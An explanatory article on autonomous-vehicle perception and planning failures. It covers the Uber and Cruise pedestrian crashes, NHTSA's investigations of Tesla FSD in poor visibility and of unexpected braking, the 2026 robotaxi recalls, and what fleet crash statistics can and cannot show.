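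According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance down began six seconds before impact, shortly before the radar's first detection, and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

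Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and used them to predict its path. It also braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even if braking could only reduce the impact. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

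In Uber's own simulation using the crash data, a September 2018 version of the software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. The simulation also used the same scene that had exposed the fault, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

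### The Cruise collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

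The law firm that Cruise had hired to review its conduct commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car's programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, which normally keeps it from blocking traffic. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected her legs while the car was driving over her, but after the first contact it did not classify or track her as a person.

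The car therefore started moving again because its software misidentified the type of collision, though tracking the woman could have prevented this. When a person disappears from the list of objects, the planner needs information on whether the person has walked away or is now too close for most of the sensors to detect. A rule that the car must stay stopped after any possible contact with a person would have protected the woman even if the software misclassified the impact, but it would also leave more cars blocking the road after minor bumps.

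In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. Exponent had access to company data that outside researchers normally lack, but it was working for Cruise's lawyers. Its findings also cover only one crash, so they can't be used to estimate how often the software misclassified other impacts.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In Tempe the sensors detected the woman, but in glare or fog a camera may not detect a vehicle ahead at all. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility involving Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

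NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with the system. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It then added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating this software, which can act as a safeguard when the object detector fails, much like the methods described earlier for flagging unfamiliar images.

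In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings with the same kinds of failure. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react to an alert travels about 42 metres before braking.

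Tesla started work on an update to the visibility software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also said that "direct photon-counting", a way of using the camera signal that it called a breakthrough, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it did not know when the visibility update had gone out or which cars had it.

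NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, quotes a post by the company that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". The letter also notes that small print on Tesla's website says FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of these statements matches what the system can do.

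The letter also requires Tesla to give the greatest distance at which FSD detects an object and the greatest distance at which it classifies one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These measurements would help separate the possible causes. If FSD could detect a stopped truck at 150 metres in fog but classify it only at 40, the detector would still be producing useful information that the planner might not be using. If both distances fell to 40 metres, a better rule for unclassified objects would not help.

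NHTSA asks Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of its visibility software, along with the size of the training data and the cut-off for each version. It also asks which confidence value triggers each warning to the driver. NHTSA could use these figures to check whether Tesla had set the cut-off too high to catch dangerous conditions, or whether the scores failed to separate clear views from poor ones at any cut-off.

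Even after a correct detection, the system still has to alert the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA is asking why. The agency also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes, warning thresholds and changes meant to reduce false braking. NHTSA had not decided by then whether the cars have a defect.

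### Unexpected braking

NHTSA's other inquiry concerned cars that braked for no apparent reason. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The agency opened the case in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer. The total is 25,900 incidents, fewer than those two counts combined, probably because some incidents appear in more than one source. None involved a recorded crash or injury.

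That is about 3.7 incidents for every 100 cars, compared with nine crashes in the low-visibility inquiry. Drivers feel every sudden stop and may complain about it, but they usually don't notice a missed detection if the road is clear or they brake themselves. A missed vehicle is most likely to be recorded after a crash, so the numbers don't show that false braking is thousands of times more common than missed vehicles.

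The absence of recorded crashes doesn't show that needless braking is harmless, but it suggests that such braking usually does less harm than failing to brake. The earlier braking threshold is based on the same assumption. Besides wrong class scores, possible causes of needless braking include misjudging the distance to a real vehicle, wrongly predicting that it will change lanes, and using the wrong speed limit.

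In a request that bears on both inquiries, NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. A higher confidence threshold could have had both effects. Counts of false braking and missed hazards before and after each update would show whether they occurred.

### Three kinds of failure in the 2026 robotaxi recalls

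Robotaxi companies also issued recalls in 2026, for faults at different stages of the driving system:

| Recall | What failed | Where a remedy has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, heavy smoke | The car did not detect the smoke | Sensors or detection |
| Waymo, flooded roads | The car recognised the water but drove in | Planning |
| Waymo, freeway work zones | The car did not recognise the work zone, or gave other hazards more weight | Detection, planning or both |

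Smoke is hard for a detector that draws boxes around objects to handle, because it has no fixed outline and may be thin enough to drive through. Like fog, it can also hide what is behind it. Engineers may filter out scattered lidar points so that the car doesn't brake for exhaust or spray, but the filter has to keep the points from dense smoke that could hide a stopped fire engine. A score for "smoke" would help only if it also reflected how much the smoke conceals.

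Better recognition alone would not have solved the problem in the flooded-road recall, because the planner also needs an estimate of the water's depth or a rule to avoid water of unknown depth. Even if a network gives "standing water" a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95, the water could be 5 or 50 centimetres deep, and its surface may hide the road below. Training on more pictures of flooded streets could improve recognition without changing the decision to drive in.

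The work-zone recall covers two faults that can look the same from outside the car. A car that enters a closed lane may have failed to recognise the cones, or it may have recognised them and still entered the lane to avoid another vehicle. More training images could help with the first fault, but fixing the second would require changing how the planner weighs the hazards. Engineers would need the car's logs to tell which fault occurred.

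### Restricting where and when the car drives

Before a company has corrected the software, it can reduce the danger by restricting the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the car may drive. It could keep robotaxis off freeways until they handle work zones properly, or stop the service in an area with a flood warning. This works quickly because the operator controls the whole fleet. The fault remains, but the cars encounter the dangerous situation less often.

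When Uber resumed public tests after the Tempe crash, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph, according to the NTSB. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres, compared with 28 metres at the Tempe car's speed. The lower speed therefore left more room to stop after a late detection of any kind, including kinds that Uber's engineers had not thought of.

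A restriction works only if a person or system detects that the car is about to leave the permitted conditions. Before the crash, Uber's software enforced the map boundary and would not start away from a mapped route. The rules also excluded heavy rain and snow, but the operator had to recognise these and stop the test. A driverless car has no operator on board, so the company has to rely on weather services, remote staff or the car's own sensors.

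Outside information is often too imprecise or arrives too late. A flood warning for a whole district doesn't show which underpass has flooded, and a road crew may set up cones before any database lists the closure. The company can suspend service more widely, but that cancels journeys the cars could have made safely. If it instead relies on the car to recognise the condition, the restriction depends on the same kind of perception that failed.

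Tesla restricts FSD much less. NHTSA quotes the company's statement that the system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The car can therefore drive into fog with FSD on, and the driver has to take over if the cameras cannot see well enough. Tesla relies on software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, so a late warning leaves less time to take over.

### What a fleet's crash rate can show

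A fleet's crash rate includes the ordinary driving that recalls leave out. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison between human drivers and the company's cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel. They reported that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The comparison covers little more than a quarter of the 200 million miles Waymo now reports.

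The comparison depends on the figures for human drivers, but people don't report every minor crash to the police, while a robotaxi company has to report many that a private driver would ignore. The human figures must also come from similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's researchers adjusted for these differences, but the company chooses where its cars drive, and no adjustment can account for every difference in weather, time of day or traffic.

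Insurance claims offer a partial check on crash figures because they don't depend on police reports. In a 2024 study of liability claims across 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. The result supports Waymo's crash figures, although Waymo's staff took part in the study.

Deaths are too rare to give the same confidence. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no worse than the US average, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the distance is −ln(0.05) / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. At that death rate, human drivers would cause 2.2 deaths on average in 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of causing none.

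Even a reliable overall crash rate is a poor measure of classification. Suppose human drivers would have 800 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 160, or 80% fewer. Twenty of the fleet's crashes involve one unusual kind of object, which the cars hit every time they meet it because their detector always fails on it. Correcting this fault would leave 140 crashes, or 82.5% fewer than the human drivers, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points.

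A fleet that often mislabels objects can also have few crashes if its cars drive slowly, leave large gaps and brake for any solid object, whatever its label. A car with perfect labels can still crash because it predicts movements badly or because another driver runs into it. Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, and in one of those it hit a bent bollard that partly blocked its lane.

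Those totals did not show that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by then, according to the NTSB. Labels had probably changed on many of these drives without consequences, because the objects stayed out of the car's way or the operator took over.

### How cases reach the files

Crash investigations show how a failure can happen, but investigators select cases for reasons largely unrelated to how common the failure is. Deaths get more attention than near misses, and a company that keeps detailed logs leaves more evidence of its mistakes than one that records little. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

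News reports can have the opposite bias and link a system to a crash before anyone has checked its logs. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash is not yet evidence about FSD's detector.

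Even with complete crash reports, calculating a crash rate for fog and glare would require the distance FSD drove in those conditions. Nine crashes in a million miles of fog and glare would be alarming, but nine in a billion might be better than human drivers manage. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so Tesla's answer alone will not show how often FSD crashes in fog or glare.
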